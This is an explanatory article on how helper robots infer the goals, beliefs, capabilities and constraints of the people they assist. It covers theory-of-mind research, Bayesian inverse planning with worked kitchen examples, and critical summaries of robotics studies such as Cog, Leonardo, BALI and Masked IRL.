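# How robots model the goals, beliefs and limits of the people they work with, and what makes this safe or unsafe

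## What it means for a robot to model its human partner

In robotics, human modelling means giving a robot an estimate of what the person beside it wants, believes and can do, so that it can use this to choose its own actions. The ideas come partly from developmental psychology, which studies how children learn to attribute thoughts to other people, and partly from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The central concept is the *human model*, the robot's rule for estimating how likely a person is to take each action, given their goal, beliefs and abilities. A good human model lets a home robot fetch what someone is about to need, while a bad one can lead it to take away the thing they were reaching for or finish a job nobody asked for. The robot can't observe a person's goals or beliefs directly, so it always acts on a guess. Most of the safety questions in this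 field concern how good that guess is and how much the robot does based on it.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Psychologists call the human version of this skill *theory of mind*. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have it, defining it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them can help predict behaviour. Both reasons also apply to robots. A robot's camera can register a person's arm going up, but the robot has to infer that the person is reaching for a kettle, and it can use that inference to predict what the person will do next.

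Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box. In one tape, the box held heavy cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not reveal the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

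The result came from one animal, and Premack and Woodruff conceded that it was not enough to choose between explanations. Sarah might have been completing a sequence she knew from her own life, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. Premack and Woodruff called the second possibility empathy and described it as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, in which Sarah would assume that the actor wants something but would not separately estimate what he knows.

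She made all three of her errors on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff guessed that a chimpanzee is too strong to see why anyone would need to unload the box before moving it. This is speculation, and the problem may simply be hard for chimpanzees, since the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's apes had largely failed it when they faced it themselves. Still, judging what someone else can do by what one can do oneself is an error that matters a good deal for helper robots.

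Knowing what a person wants is enough to predict their behaviour as long as their beliefs about the world are correct. To test whether an observer also tracks beliefs, an experimenter needs a case where the person has a *false belief*, meaning that they take something to be true that is not. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a case in 1983. Children saw a character put an object in one place and leave. While he was away, someone moved the object to another place, and the children then had to say where he would look for it when he returned. A child who represents the character's false belief names the old place, while a child who answers from the facts names the new one.

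According to the abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, success rose steeply with age. None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the old place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain much of this, because the four-to-six-year-olds had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of their errors.

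Roboticists mostly borrow a later version, in which Anne moves Sally's toy from a basket to a box while Sally is out. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes its two control questions: where the toy is now, and where it was at first. Psychologists still argue over whether infants show some of this ability earlier, on tests that measure where they look. The age does not matter for a robot, but the logic of the test still applies. To pass, the robot must keep its record of the world separate from its record of what the person believes about the world.

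### The same movement, read four ways

The robot also has to distinguish what a person wants from what she can physically do. For example, a woman might come into a kitchen to make either tea or soup. The kettle is on a high shelf and a pan is in a low cupboard, and nobody has told the robot whether she can raise her arm. If she opens the low cupboard, she may want soup, or she may be unable to reach the kettle.

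The simplest explanation is that her *goal* is to make soup and she is getting the pan. But she may want tea and have the mistaken *belief* that the kettle is still in the cupboard where it was last week. She may also know where the kettle is but lack the *capability* to reach it, so she will boil the water in the pan. Or she may be physically able to reach it but face a *constraint*, because delivery boxes are stacked in front of the shelf.

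The robot's cameras record the same thing in each case, but the useful response differs. If she wants soup, the robot might get out the stock. If she is mistaken about the kettle, it can briefly correct her. If she cannot lift her arm, it should offer to bring the kettle down, and if the boxes are in her way, it should offer to move them.

Capabilities and constraints both limit a person's options, but a robot should remember them differently. A stiff shoulder will also matter at the wardrobe, and perhaps tomorrow, while the boxes matter only until someone moves them. Neither is a mental state, so strictly speaking neither belongs to theory of mind. Mao and colleagues, for instance, organise their survey around beliefs, desires and intentions. But a robot that ignores the body and the boxes will still get the mental states wrong, because it will mistake a lack of options for a preference,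 as when it concludes in the kitchen that the person wants soup.

### The vocabulary of decisions

Six terms from decision theory turn these readings into something a robot can compute.

- A *state*, written $s$, is everything about the situation that bears on the decision: where the kettle and the pan are, which doors stand open, how far the woman has got.
- An *action*, $a$, is something that she or the robot can do at one step, such as opening the cupboard, reaching for the shelf or waiting.
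- A *policy*, $π(a|s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A human model is a policy with extra inputs, namely the person's goal, beliefs and abilities.
- A *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, is a numerical statement of how good each outcome is for a given goal. If the goal is tea, a state with hot tea in it scores high, and each bit of effort along the way costs a little.
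- *Bayes' rule*, $P(h|o) = P(o|h)P(h)/P(o)$, updates the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after an observation $o$. The robot starts with the probability it gave $h$ beforehand, multiplies by how probable $h$ makes the observation, and divides by how probable the observation was overall. The result is the *posterior*. Opening the low cupboard raises the posterior of "soup" only to the extent that someone who wants soup is likelier to open it than someone who wants tea.
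- A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, $(S, A, T, R, Ω, O)$, is a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation is out of sight. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $R$ is the reward function, $Ω$ is the set of possible observations and $O$ gives their probabilities. The decision-maker cannot see the state, so it carries a probability for every state it might be in and updates these with Bayes' rule.

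A POMDP can describe the woman, who has not yet looked inside the cupboard and acts on her own probabilities about where the kettle is. Her belief is false if it assigns most of the probability to a state the world is not in. A POMDP can also describe the robot's problem, where the variables the robot cannot observe directly include her goal, her beliefs and the state of her shoulder.

Researchers often start with a *gridworld*, a board of square cells where the state is the cell someone occupies and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. In a gridworld, as in the kitchen, an observer can work backwards from someone's actions to the reward function behind them by assuming that people act to gain as much reward as they can for as little cost. This procedure is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Mao and colleagues trace the assumption to cognitive science. They also note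 that real people have limited information, thinking ability and time, so their behaviour does not fully reveal what they want.

### From Cog to probabilistic models

Robot builders drew on psychology before they turned to mathematics. Cog was a humanoid torso with a head and two arms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, a paper Scassellati wrote for a robotics conference in 2000, proposed giving Cog the precursors of theory of mind in roughly the order in which infants acquire them: telling agents from objects, following a gaze, and only much later representing beliefs. Little of this existed yet. Cog could find faces and eyes, but the software for telling living from lifeless motion was still planned, and it would have classed a tree moving in the wind as alive.

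A year later, *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2001) restated the problem in computer science terms, as representing another agent's hidden state from its observable behaviour. By then Cog could detect simple intentions from movement alone. The software recorded an approach when the headings of a moving hand and its target differed by less than 20 degrees on average and the distance between them did not grow. In one demonstration, a woman reached for a toy block. Cog classified the reach as an attempt to get the block, and then reached for the block too. Scassellati called this behaviour "selfish", and it is a useful early warning that a robot can identify a person's goal correctly and still not help them.

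He left beliefs for later. He suggested a starting rule, "if he sees what I see, then he knows what I know", and reported that no existing system could pass a false-belief test on real-world input. He added in a footnote that the test is trivial for a program that receives the scene as ready-made facts, along with the rules to apply to them, so a machine's pass means little if it was given the scene in that form.

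Leonardo, a later MIT humanoid, got further by simulation, interpreting a person's actions with the same systems it used to produce its own. *Toward Helpful Robot Teammates* (Gray and Breazeal, 2005) describes the steps. A motion-capture suit supplied the person's joint angles, and the software mapped them onto Leonardo's joints and looked for the nearest movement in the robot's repertoire. It then searched for actions that would produce such a movement and discarded those that made no sense in context, such as pressing a button when there was none near the hand. Finally, it assigned to the person the goal Leonardo would have had in performing that action. Since each action came with a test for success, Leonardo could detect when the person had failed, and would repeat the action for them or try to supply a missing precondition.

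This approach is attractive because it is economical and produces inferences that the robot can act on. It is a software version of what Premack and Woodruff called empathy, and it has the limit they described. Leonardo could recognise only movements that it could make itself, and it assumed that a person making one had the goal it would have had. In the invented kitchen, a robot like this can reach the shelf, so it would go to the low cupboard only if it were making soup. When the woman with the bad shoulder goes there, the robot would wrongly infer that she is making soup and bring her a pan.

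Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, extended the design with a separate model of the person's beliefs, which they tested on tasks adapted from the false-belief test. They drew on the computer scientist Martha Pollack's criticism of earlier plan-recognition programs. These programs treated a plan as a recipe and ignored the beliefs that had led the person to adopt it, so they could not recognise a plan based on a mistaken belief.

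Leonardo's matching procedure settled on one action and one goal, whereas a Bayesian model assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. In one experiment that Mao and colleagues describe, the model is given a single path across a campus, walked by someone looking for lunch, and estimates both which food truck the walker prefers and where they thought the trucks were. Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2025), in *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics*, trace the approach back to models of children's reasoning. In one pair of these models, a "copy theorist" forms beliefs from the world alone, while a "perspective theorist" also takes account of what the person could see, so only the second can represent a false belief.

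On actual robots, though, Hellou and colleagues found that probabilistic models were less common than other kinds, and judged them poor at generalising to new situations. The alternative is to learn the human model from data, but this can require a great deal of it. The neural network ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that an infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. These figures are based on one network trained from scratch in simple simulated worlds, so they don't show how much data learned models need in general.

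### Why reacting is not enough

A helper robot does not always need to model its human partner. Sometimes it can simply respond to movements and obey commands. If the robot has one job and everything relevant is in view, a fixed rule will produce the same behaviour as a model of the person and will be much easier to check.

Scassellati illustrates the limits of fixed rules with the example of something creeping up on you. A robot with the rule "if something creeps up on a person, point at it" will point whether or not you have already noticed. A robot that estimates what you have seen can warn you only when you need it, and can do the same for a pan boiling over or a wet floor. Copying movements has a similar problem to following fixed rules, because the robot will copy failed actions too. Gray and Breazeal wanted Leonardo to respond to what the person was trying to do, which differs from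 what the person physically does when an attempt fails.

Commands help, but they don't always reveal what a person wants. A woman who says "Pass me the pan" may want soup, or she may want tea and be settling for the pan because she has given up on the kettle because of her shoulder. If she wants tea, a robot that only obeys will never discover that it could have offered her the kettle. But it is worse for the robot to assume she wants tea and bring the kettle instead, because it would be overruling her based on a guess about her shoulder.

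A builder therefore has to handle four steps in order. First, the robot infers the person's goal, beliefs, capabilities and constraints. Second, it chooses what it should pursue itself, which is a separate question, as Cog's grab for the block shows. One formal answer is *assistance games*, where person and robot share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Third, the robot acts, which can mean asking or waiting. Fourth, it checks whether its estimate was right. If the robot sets the kettle on the counter and the woman pushes it aside and fills the pan with stock, the estimate was wrong, and the robot needs a way to register that before it reaches for anything else.

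## Working out what the person is trying to do

The robot first has to infer the person's goal, because it can't choose a useful action without some idea of what the person wants. The usual method is *inverse planning*, in which the robot works out which goal would make the person's observed actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, where someone who wants tea works out that she needs the kettle. A robot that sees her go to the cupboard might infer that she wants tea or soup. The robot needs a list of possible goals, a score for each action under each goal, and a rule for how reliably people choose high-scoring actions.

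### Inverse planning, step by step

In the kitchen example, the robot lists two candidate goals, tea and soup, and gives each a prior probability. For each goal, it then calculates the value of every action the woman could take. This value, $Q(a,g)$, is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ now and then acts sensibly towards goal $g$. If she wants tea, going to the low cupboard has some value because she can boil water in a pan, but going to the shelf with the kettle has more.

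People don't always take the best action, so the robot has to turn these values into probabilities. It usually does this by assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

$P(a|g) = \exp(β Q(a,g)) / Σ_{a'} \exp(β Q(a',g))$

The sum in the denominator covers all the actions open to her, so the probabilities add up to one. The number $β$ sets how closely her choices follow the values. Finally, the robot applies Bayes' rule to each goal, $P(g|a) ∝ P(a|g)P(g)$, and scales the results to add up to one.

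With $β = 1$ and equal priors, the invented figures are as follows.

| Action | Value if tea | Probability if tea | Value if soup | Probability if soup | Posterior of soup after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the high shelf | 3 | 0.844 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Open the low cupboard | 1 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.909 | 0.89 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.52 |

She opens the low cupboard. Someone who wants soup does this with probability $e^3/(e^0 + e^3 + e^0) = 0.909$, and someone who wants tea does it with probability $e^1/(e^3 + e^1 + e^0) = 0.114$. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior depends only on the ratio of these likelihoods, about eight to one, and the probability that she wants soup is $0.909/(0.909 + 0.114) = 0.89$. If she had stood still, the robot would have learned almost nothing, because waiting is about equally unlikely under either goal.

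The prior can easily outweigh a single observation. If the robot's prior is that she makes tea nine times out of ten at this hour, the same open cupboard raises the probability of soup to only 0.47. The result also assumes that she could have reached for the high shelf, and it changes if the robot doubts this.

$β$ measures how well the woman's choices match the values that the robot calculated, not how clever or careful she is. She may look erratic because she is tired, or because the robot has the values wrong. With $β = 0$ she picks at random, so the robot learns nothing from her actions and the probability of soup stays at 0.5. The cupboard gives a posterior of 0.75 at $β = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $β = 2$. As $β$ grows without limit, she always takes the best action. $β$ has meaning only relative to the scale of the values, since doubling every value has the same effect as doubling $β$.

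### Whether people infer goals this way

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the method against human judgment. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three goals marked A, B and C. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The computer model gave the alien a small penalty for every step until it arrived, so that shorter routes had higher values, and then applied the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule.

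In some mazes a wall had a gap in it, and the shortest way to B led through the gap. When the alien went round the wall instead, viewers took into account the route it had passed up and rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, although its latest steps suited both equally well. If the alien then turned towards B, viewers switched to B at once.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. One gave the alien a single fixed goal, another let the goal change with some probability at each step, and a third allowed a stop along the way. They also tried a shortcut that ignored the earlier path and picked whatever the alien had last moved towards, which is close to how Cog detected a reach. The changing-goal version matched people's average ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97. The shortcut reached 0.96, the version with a stop 0.93 and the fixed-goal version 0.82.

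The shortcut did almost as well as the best model because most paths pointed at one goal throughout. It failed mainly in the mazes with a gap, where the useful evidence came several steps earlier. If a robot only has to deal with people who walk straight to what they want, its builder could reasonably use the shortcut to save computation.

In a second experiment, sixteen people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model dropped to 0.57 and the model with a stop to 0.58, because each could give only one answer for the entire path. The changing-goal model stayed at 0.95, and the shortcut scored 0.91.

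In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at $β = 0.5$ and the changing-goal model at $β = 2$. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it treated detours as noise. A robot can make the same mistake if the true explanation for a person's behaviour is missing from its list. The person will then look irrational to it, so a low estimate of $β$ may be a sign that the list is too short.

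These experiments measured the model's agreement with human observers, not its accuracy. The alien was a dot following a scripted path, so there was no real goal to check the model's inferences against. The alien could also see the whole maze, so the model never had to account for the alien being mistaken about where things were.

### What a robot gains by inferring goals

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had real goals to check against because participants clicked on the task they wanted to do next. The 196 people in the analysis took part online. Each steered a cartoon figure around a screen and worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks as fast as possible. Some tasks needed both partners at once.

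Each participant worked with three robots, which all started with the fastest plan for the pair. One kept to that plan unless it became unworkable. A reactive robot replanned each time the participant reached a task, and a predictive robot replanned while the participant was still on the way. The predictive robot received the true goal as soon as the participant clicked in half the cases, and for the other half of participants it had to infer the goal from movement, using the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule. The researchers made the figure travel in a curve that first veered to one side, because on a straight path the robot would nearly always have guessed correctly immediately.

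The inferring robot was wrong about the person's goal 27% of the time. Even so, people finished each round 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the reactive robot, which saved 0.52 seconds over the fixed one. A robot with perfect knowledge of the goal saved 0.69 seconds over the reactive one, so imperfect inference gave about two thirds of the benefit of perfect knowledge. Person and robot also got in each other's way less, going for the same one-person task 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive one, 8.6% with the inferring one and 1.5% with the one that had perfect knowledge.

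People rated the inferring robot 0.91 points higher than the reactive one on seven-point scales covering qualities such as trust, fluency and perceptiveness.

Half a second is not much, and Liu and colleagues had picked layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, though not always in the predictive robot's favour. The more important limitation is that mistakes had almost no consequences, because a virtual robot that guessed wrong could turn round a moment later. A kitchen robot can't take back stock it has already poured into the pan, so an error rate of 27%, which hardly mattered in the virtual task, might be unacceptable when cooking.

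The survey *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) reports that several groups have replicated an early finding that anticipating people's actions makes teamwork more fluent and users more satisfied. It also covers neural networks that infer intentions directly from movements. These networks require fewer assumptions from their designers and can be more accurate than basic Bayesian models, but they need a lot of data and their predictions are hard to explain. A Bayesian model's reasoning is easy to inspect, though its results depend heavily on the designer's choices, including the priors.

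Hoffman and colleagues conclude that most systems of either kind work in narrow domains and predict only a short way ahead. The kitchen calculation is also narrow, because it assumes that the woman's goal is on the robot's list and stays the same throughout, and it doesn't use anything she says.

### Goals that are not on any list

A kitchen with thirty ingredients allows far more dishes than anyone could list in advance. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALI, a method that uses a language model to generate the list during the task. Once the person has taken an action and stated a preference, such as wanting something sweet and healthy, the model proposes dishes that fit both and scores them. It adds or drops dishes as the person continues.

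The robot then has to choose its own next action. A language model scores how relevant each available action is to each candidate dish, $F_g(a)$, and to each stated preference, $F_l(a)$. The robot adds these up with adjustable weights:

$S(a) = Σ_g w_g F_g(a) + Σ_l w_l F_l(a)$

The robot compares sequences a few moves long, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats this after the person's next move. Fetching fruit scores well if the person might be making fruit oatmeal or a parfait, so the robot can help before it knows which. When it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting the person, it asks a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

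The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which a simulated person made one of thirty recipes that took about 23 steps on average. They counted the unnecessary steps in each session and measured how often the right dish was the robot's top guess or among its top three. GOOD, one of the methods they compared, infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone.

| Method | Extra steps | Top guess right | Right dish in top three |
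|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model choosing actions from preferences | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

When it asked no questions, BALI's top guess was the right dish hardly more often than GOOD's, but BALI wasted only about a third as many steps. This is probably because the right dish was nearly always among its top three guesses and it favoured actions that suited several dishes. The result suggests that helper robots can do a good deal of useful work without settling on one goal. BALI needed to ask an average of about two questions per session to get its top guess right three times out of four.

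Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 6 to 7% of the session. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. If every later guess was right, the top guess should have been right at least 93% of the time, but they report 75 to 79%. The two measures may count different things, and the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

When BALI asked no questions, giving it the list of thirty recipes reduced extra steps from 4.9 to 1.9. The test without the list was still fairly easy. The simulated cook never made a mistake, and every true goal was an ordinary pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie or parfait, a kind of dish that appears many times in a language model's training text. The test therefore doesn't show that BALI could work out a family recipe that has never been published.

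BALI is also less transparent than the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann rule compares what the person did with what else they could have done, which is how Baker's viewers learned something from a gap that the alien had ignored. BALI's scores measure how well a dish fits the actions so far, without explicitly comparing those actions with the alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that using a language model as the judge makes the scores variable and opaque.

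Only three trials used a physical robot arm, and the participants were members of the same research group who hadn't worked on the project. They said each action aloud so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to compute at each step. One person was making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in. Another was making a salad and objected when the robot poured oil into the bowl. These trials show that the parts work together on real hardware, but three sessions are too few to show how often the robot helps.

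### Goals that change midway

BALI's tests also assumed that the person wants the same dish throughout. People change their minds, and a Bayesian robot can allow for this by giving old evidence less weight. Suppose the kitchen robot assumes a 10% chance that the woman switches between tea and soup from one step to the next. Its 0.89 probability for soup then becomes $0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.81$ before she does anything else. Because the robot is now less sure she wants soup, it needs less new evidence to conclude that she wants tea.

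However, fading discounts all earlier actions, including those that are still relevant. Suppose she chops lettuce and other vegetables for a salad, then decides to make a stew and uses the other vegetables in it. A robot that forgets the chopping loses a useful clue about what she might be making now, while one that remembers everything will keep trying to find a goal that explains the lettuce, even though she has abandoned the salad.

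In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tried to have a robot sort out which of a person's past actions still matter after the person changes goals. They gave the robot a list of goals and, for each one, many sequences of actions that would achieve it. The robot checks whether any goal could still explain the actions it is tracking. If none can, it concludes that the person has changed goals. It then drops past actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest sequences, until the remaining actions fit a goal again. It keeps up to three such versions of the history and takes all of them into account when planning its next move.

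The simulation used thirty recipes, each of which could change into any of the other twenty-nine, giving 870 pairs. Some simulated people never changed goal, some changed goal but always acted sensibly, and others changed goal and had a 10% chance of a mistake at every step. The main comparison was with an earlier Bayesian method that relies mostly on recent actions. When the goal changed, the new method settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, even when the person made mistakes. When the goal stayed the same, both methods stopped guessing wrongly around the halfway point.

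Only part of this advantage comes from better inference. The new robot also chose actions that would lead the person to reveal the goal, which the earlier method did not do. The experiment tested both ideas together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The robot's test for a switch is cautious because it can't be sure the person has changed goals while a single goal still fits their actions. If two recipes share most of their steps, it may keep helping with the old one for a while. In a trial with a physical robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, whereas the earlier method had trouble until the final step. The trial covered only one switch, which was scripted and made by someone who knew the system.

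Ghose and colleagues' system still needed a complete list of goals, and the robot and person had to take strict turns without repeating an action. So one of the two Yale systems has handled goals that are not on a list, and the other has handled goals that change, but neither has been shown to follow a person who gives up on the salad and improvises.

### Vague instructions

When people tell a robot what they want, they tend to leave out most of what it needs to know. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) gives the example of asking someone to bring some milk. A person would look in the fridge, or go and find the kitchen if there was no fridge in sight. A person who saw a sleeping baby on the way would also move quietly without being told. A robot needs someone to tell it that milk is kept in the fridge and that it should be quiet around a sleeping baby.

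Speakers who leave things out are following a convention rather than being careless. Leahy and Siu include it in their list: people give as much information as the listener needs and no more. This works between people because they share so much background. What they leave out is often a limit on how to reach the goal, not the goal itself, so a robot can identify the goal correctly and still pursue it in a way nobody wanted. Experts are especially likely to leave out these limits because their skills have become automatic.

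Leahy and Siu's argument is theoretical. It draws on research into infants, communication and law, and they leave practical tests of their proposed design method to later work. In a small illustration from the BALI trials, one participant asked for "something quick" and another for "something healthy", without naming a dish. But the robot had prompted them for a food preference, so this is weak evidence of how people would talk unprompted.

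Showing the robot what to do can fill in some of what the words leave out. With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot can use such demonstrations to estimate a reward function instead of picking from a list of goals. It might estimate, for instance, how much the person minds a mug passing close to a laptop. A common version of the method applies the Boltzmann idea to whole paths:

$P(τ|θ) ∝ \exp(R_θ(τ))$

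Here $τ$ is a path, such as the route of a robot arm across a table, $R_θ(τ)$ is the total reward along it, and $θ$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward function. The robot changes $θ$ to make the paths that people demonstrated as probable as possible.

Many reward functions fit the same demonstration. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in a curve around a laptop. They may want to protect the laptop, keep the mug close to the person sitting opposite, or simply prefer curved paths. With few demonstrations, the robot can easily learn the wrong feature and then behave oddly when someone moves the laptop.

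In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used language to narrow down what the person is trying to do. They represented each situation the robot arm faced as 19 numbers, covering the position and angle of its hand and the locations of the person, laptop and table. A language model took an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop" and produced a mask, which marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant.

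The simplest use of a mask would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, but then a single error by the language model would hide something important for good. Hwang and colleagues used a softer penalty. During training they shifted one supposedly irrelevant number at random and penalised the reward function if its output changed:

$J(θ) = L_{IRL}(θ) + λ L_{mask}(θ)$

The first term measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations, the second measures how much it reacts to irrelevant numbers, and $λ$ sets the balance between them. If the mask is wrong but the demonstrations clearly show that a number matters, the reward function can still use it. In the experiments, deleting numbers worked well when the mask was perfect but badly when the mask came from the language model, while the softer version worked well with both masks.

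Vague instructions needed another step. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to explain why the paths differ. If the demonstrated path goes well around the table and the shortest path doesn't, the person probably meant the table. As with the alien and the gap, the evidence is the easier route that the person didn't take.

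In simulation, an earlier method that used language without a mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. The clarifying step recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time and also improved the masks. With vague instructions, only 53% of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were relevant. This rose to 71% after clarification, compared with 79% when the instruction was clear to begin with.

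The researchers collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a physical arm by hand. They used the learned reward functions to choose among test paths and measured how much worse each choice was than the best path available. This shortfall was 44.8% smaller with masks from the language model than with the earlier method.

The clarification results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers ran that step five times and trained on the instructions from the most accurate run, which a robot in someone's home could not identify. They also counted a clarification as correct if the right answer was among the suggestions, although there was usually only one suggestion. The test covered six simple preferences about staying close to or away from a table, a laptop or a person.

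These tests also left out real speech, which brings hesitations, corrections and recognition errors. A program produced the vague instructions by removing a word or phrase from a clear one, leaving "Stay close" or just "Table". When the clarifying step fails, as it did about a quarter of the time, the robot may end up with a definite instruction that the person never gave, such as avoiding the table when they meant the laptop.

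## Keeping track of what the person knows and believes

Most of the methods so far assume that the person knows where everything is. But people in a real kitchen leave the room, look away and forget, and then act sensibly on outdated information. A robot that doesn't allow for this will misread them. A helper robot also creates many of these situations by moving things while nobody is watching.

### A second record of the world

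To represent a false belief, a robot needs one record of how things are and another of how the person takes them to be. In Leonardo, the MIT humanoid, the same software kept both records and only the input differed. As Breazeal and colleagues describe it, the robot's sensors produced a set of observations $O$ at every step, all of which went into its own record. The person's record received only

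$O' = \{P(o) : o ∈ O, V(o) = 1\}$

Here $V(o)$ is 1 if the person could see the thing observed and 0 if not, and $P$ converts that thing's position to the person's point of view. Leonardo projected a cone from the person's head in the direction they were facing, and set $V(o)$ to 0 for anything outside the cone or behind an obstacle it had detected.

The second record lets the robot keep track of what the person saw earlier. A single record with each object tagged as visible or not visible to the person would be simpler, but the tags would describe only the present. In an example from Breazeal and colleagues, a person leaves the room, and someone else swaps the snacks in two boxes and closes the lids. When the person comes back, the robot adds the closed lids to the second record, because the person can see them, but keeps the snacks where the person last saw them. A tag would show only that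 the snacks are out of sight.

The cone measures what a person could see, which may be more than they noticed. Some facts also can't be seen. Favier, Shekhar and Alami, in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, use the example of a person and a robot cooking pasta. If the robot turns on the stove and salts the water while the person is fetching the pasta, the person will see on returning that the stove is on. They won't know about the salt unless they taste the water or were there when the robot added it. The robot therefore has to store how a person could learn each kind of fact.

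Favier and colleagues use *co-presence*, roughly whether the person was there when an action happened, to decide which of these hidden facts the person has learned. Co-presence is easier to detect than line of sight, but someone who is present can still miss the action, for example because they are on the phone. They accept that a robot can't plan for such unpredictable inattention and can only react to it.

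People also learn things by being told, but they may not believe what they hear. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, worked through two cases in which a user sends a robot to fetch a ball, and the robot finds a teddy bear in its place. The robot reports that someone has moved the toys. If the user then sends it to the other location, the model infers that the user believes the report. If the user instead tells it to pick up the toy in front of it, the model infers that the user still thinks this toy is the ball, and changes its estimate only once the user can see the robot holding the bear.

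The second inference is reasonable but not certain. The user may have understood and not cared which toy came first. A robot should probably record what it has told someone without assuming that they now believe it.

### The cupboard calculation

The second record supplies a probability for each thing the person might believe. The robot can then extend inverse planning by asking how probable the action is under each combination of a goal $g$ and a belief $b$:

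$P(g,b|a) ∝ P(a|g,b)P(b)P(g)$

To find the probability of a goal by itself, it adds up all the combinations that contain that goal.

Suppose, in another invented case, that the woman keeps her tea and cereal in the left cupboard. While she is out, the robot moves the tea to the right cupboard. When she comes back, she opens the left one. The probability that she would do this is 0.9 if she wants cereal, 0.9 if she wants tea and thinks it is still there, and 0.1 if she wants tea and knows it was moved. Before she opens it, she is equally likely to want tea or cereal.

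A robot with only one record assumes that she knows what it knows, so it gives tea a probability of $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10$ and may well fetch a bowl. A robot with a second record takes into account that she was out. It gives a probability of 0.9 to her still holding the old belief and 0.1 to her having found out somehow.

| What she wants | Where she thinks the tea is | Probability before | Chance of opening the left cupboard | Probability after |
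|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Left (old belief) | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Tea | Right (knows of the move) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cereal | Left (old belief) | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Cereal | Right (knows of the move) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The two rows for tea add up to 0.48, so the better model makes the robot much less certain. It should be, because someone who wants tea and hasn't heard about the move behaves just like someone who wants cereal. The first robot was confident about the cereal only because it assumed she knew about the move. If the second robot had given the old belief a probability of only 0.5, it would have put tea at 0.36.

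Her next action can make her goal clearer. Suppose she looks into the cupboard and closes it without taking anything. If people looking for tea would do this nine times in ten and people looking for cereal once in ten, the probability that she wants tea rises from 0.48 to 0.89. The robot also has to record that she no longer thinks the tea is on the left but still doesn't know where it is.

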